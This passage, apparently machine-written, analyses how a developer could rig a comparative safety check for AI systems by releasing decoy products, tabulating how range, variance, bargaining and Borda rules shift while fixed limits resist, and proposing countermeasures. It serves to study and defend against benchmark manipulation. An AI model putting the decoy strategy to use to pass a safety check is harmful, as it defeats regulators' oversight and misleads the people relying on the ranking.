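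*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* recounts that HELM, a Stanford project that compares language models, used average scores instead of mean win rates in a new leaderboard in 2025, partly because a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are on the list. Ranking by average score removes that dependence but is easier to manipulate by training on the test.

A developer can exploit this in a safety check by releasing a decoy, a product whose only purpose is to change how others score. Suppose the developer of X adds a system with a welfare loss of 20 and 100 violations per thousand sessions to the original list of six. Nobody would approve or use it. The table gives the credence in the welfare measure at which X begins to pass, with the worst scores on the list as the disagreement point for bargaining. (All the calculations in this part are derived.)

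| Rule | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Bargaining | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Borda | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Union check | never | never |
| Fixed limits of 50 and 5 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The rule in the last row divides each score by its limit and passes X if X's weighted total is no higher than T's. The decoy does not affect that calculation or the union check, because neither uses the other systems' scores. The results of the first three rules shift most because the decoy stretches the scale for violations.

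The Borda rule limits the effect of any single decoy, however bad it is, but a developer can release several. Each product with a welfare loss between 16 and 23 and more than 2 violations adds a place between X and T on welfare loss, the measure where X is better. With k such decoys, X passes at a credence of 2/(3 + k) or more, so 17 decoys lower the required credence to 0.10. T's developer could respond by releasing products with between 0 and 2 violations and a welfare loss above 23. At equal credence, X then passes if its developer releases at least one more decoy than T's does.

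The regulator could leave out dominated systems, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest for bargaining. This would remove the decoys in X's favour, because system Q has less welfare loss and fewer violations than any of them. She could also admit only systems that people use, though a company with many customers could still put a decoy into service. Even with fixed scaling, developers who know when she will draw up the list can release decoys beforehand, so she would do better to choose the systems from a period before she announced the method.

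Fixed limits make decoys useless, so developers would have more reason to argue about the limits. If the violation limit rose from 5 to 15, one violation would count as much as 3.3 units of welfare loss instead of 10, and X would pass at equal credence. A developer can release a decoy without anyone's agreement, but would have to seek a higher limit openly, by presenting evidence to the regulator or challenging her decision in court.
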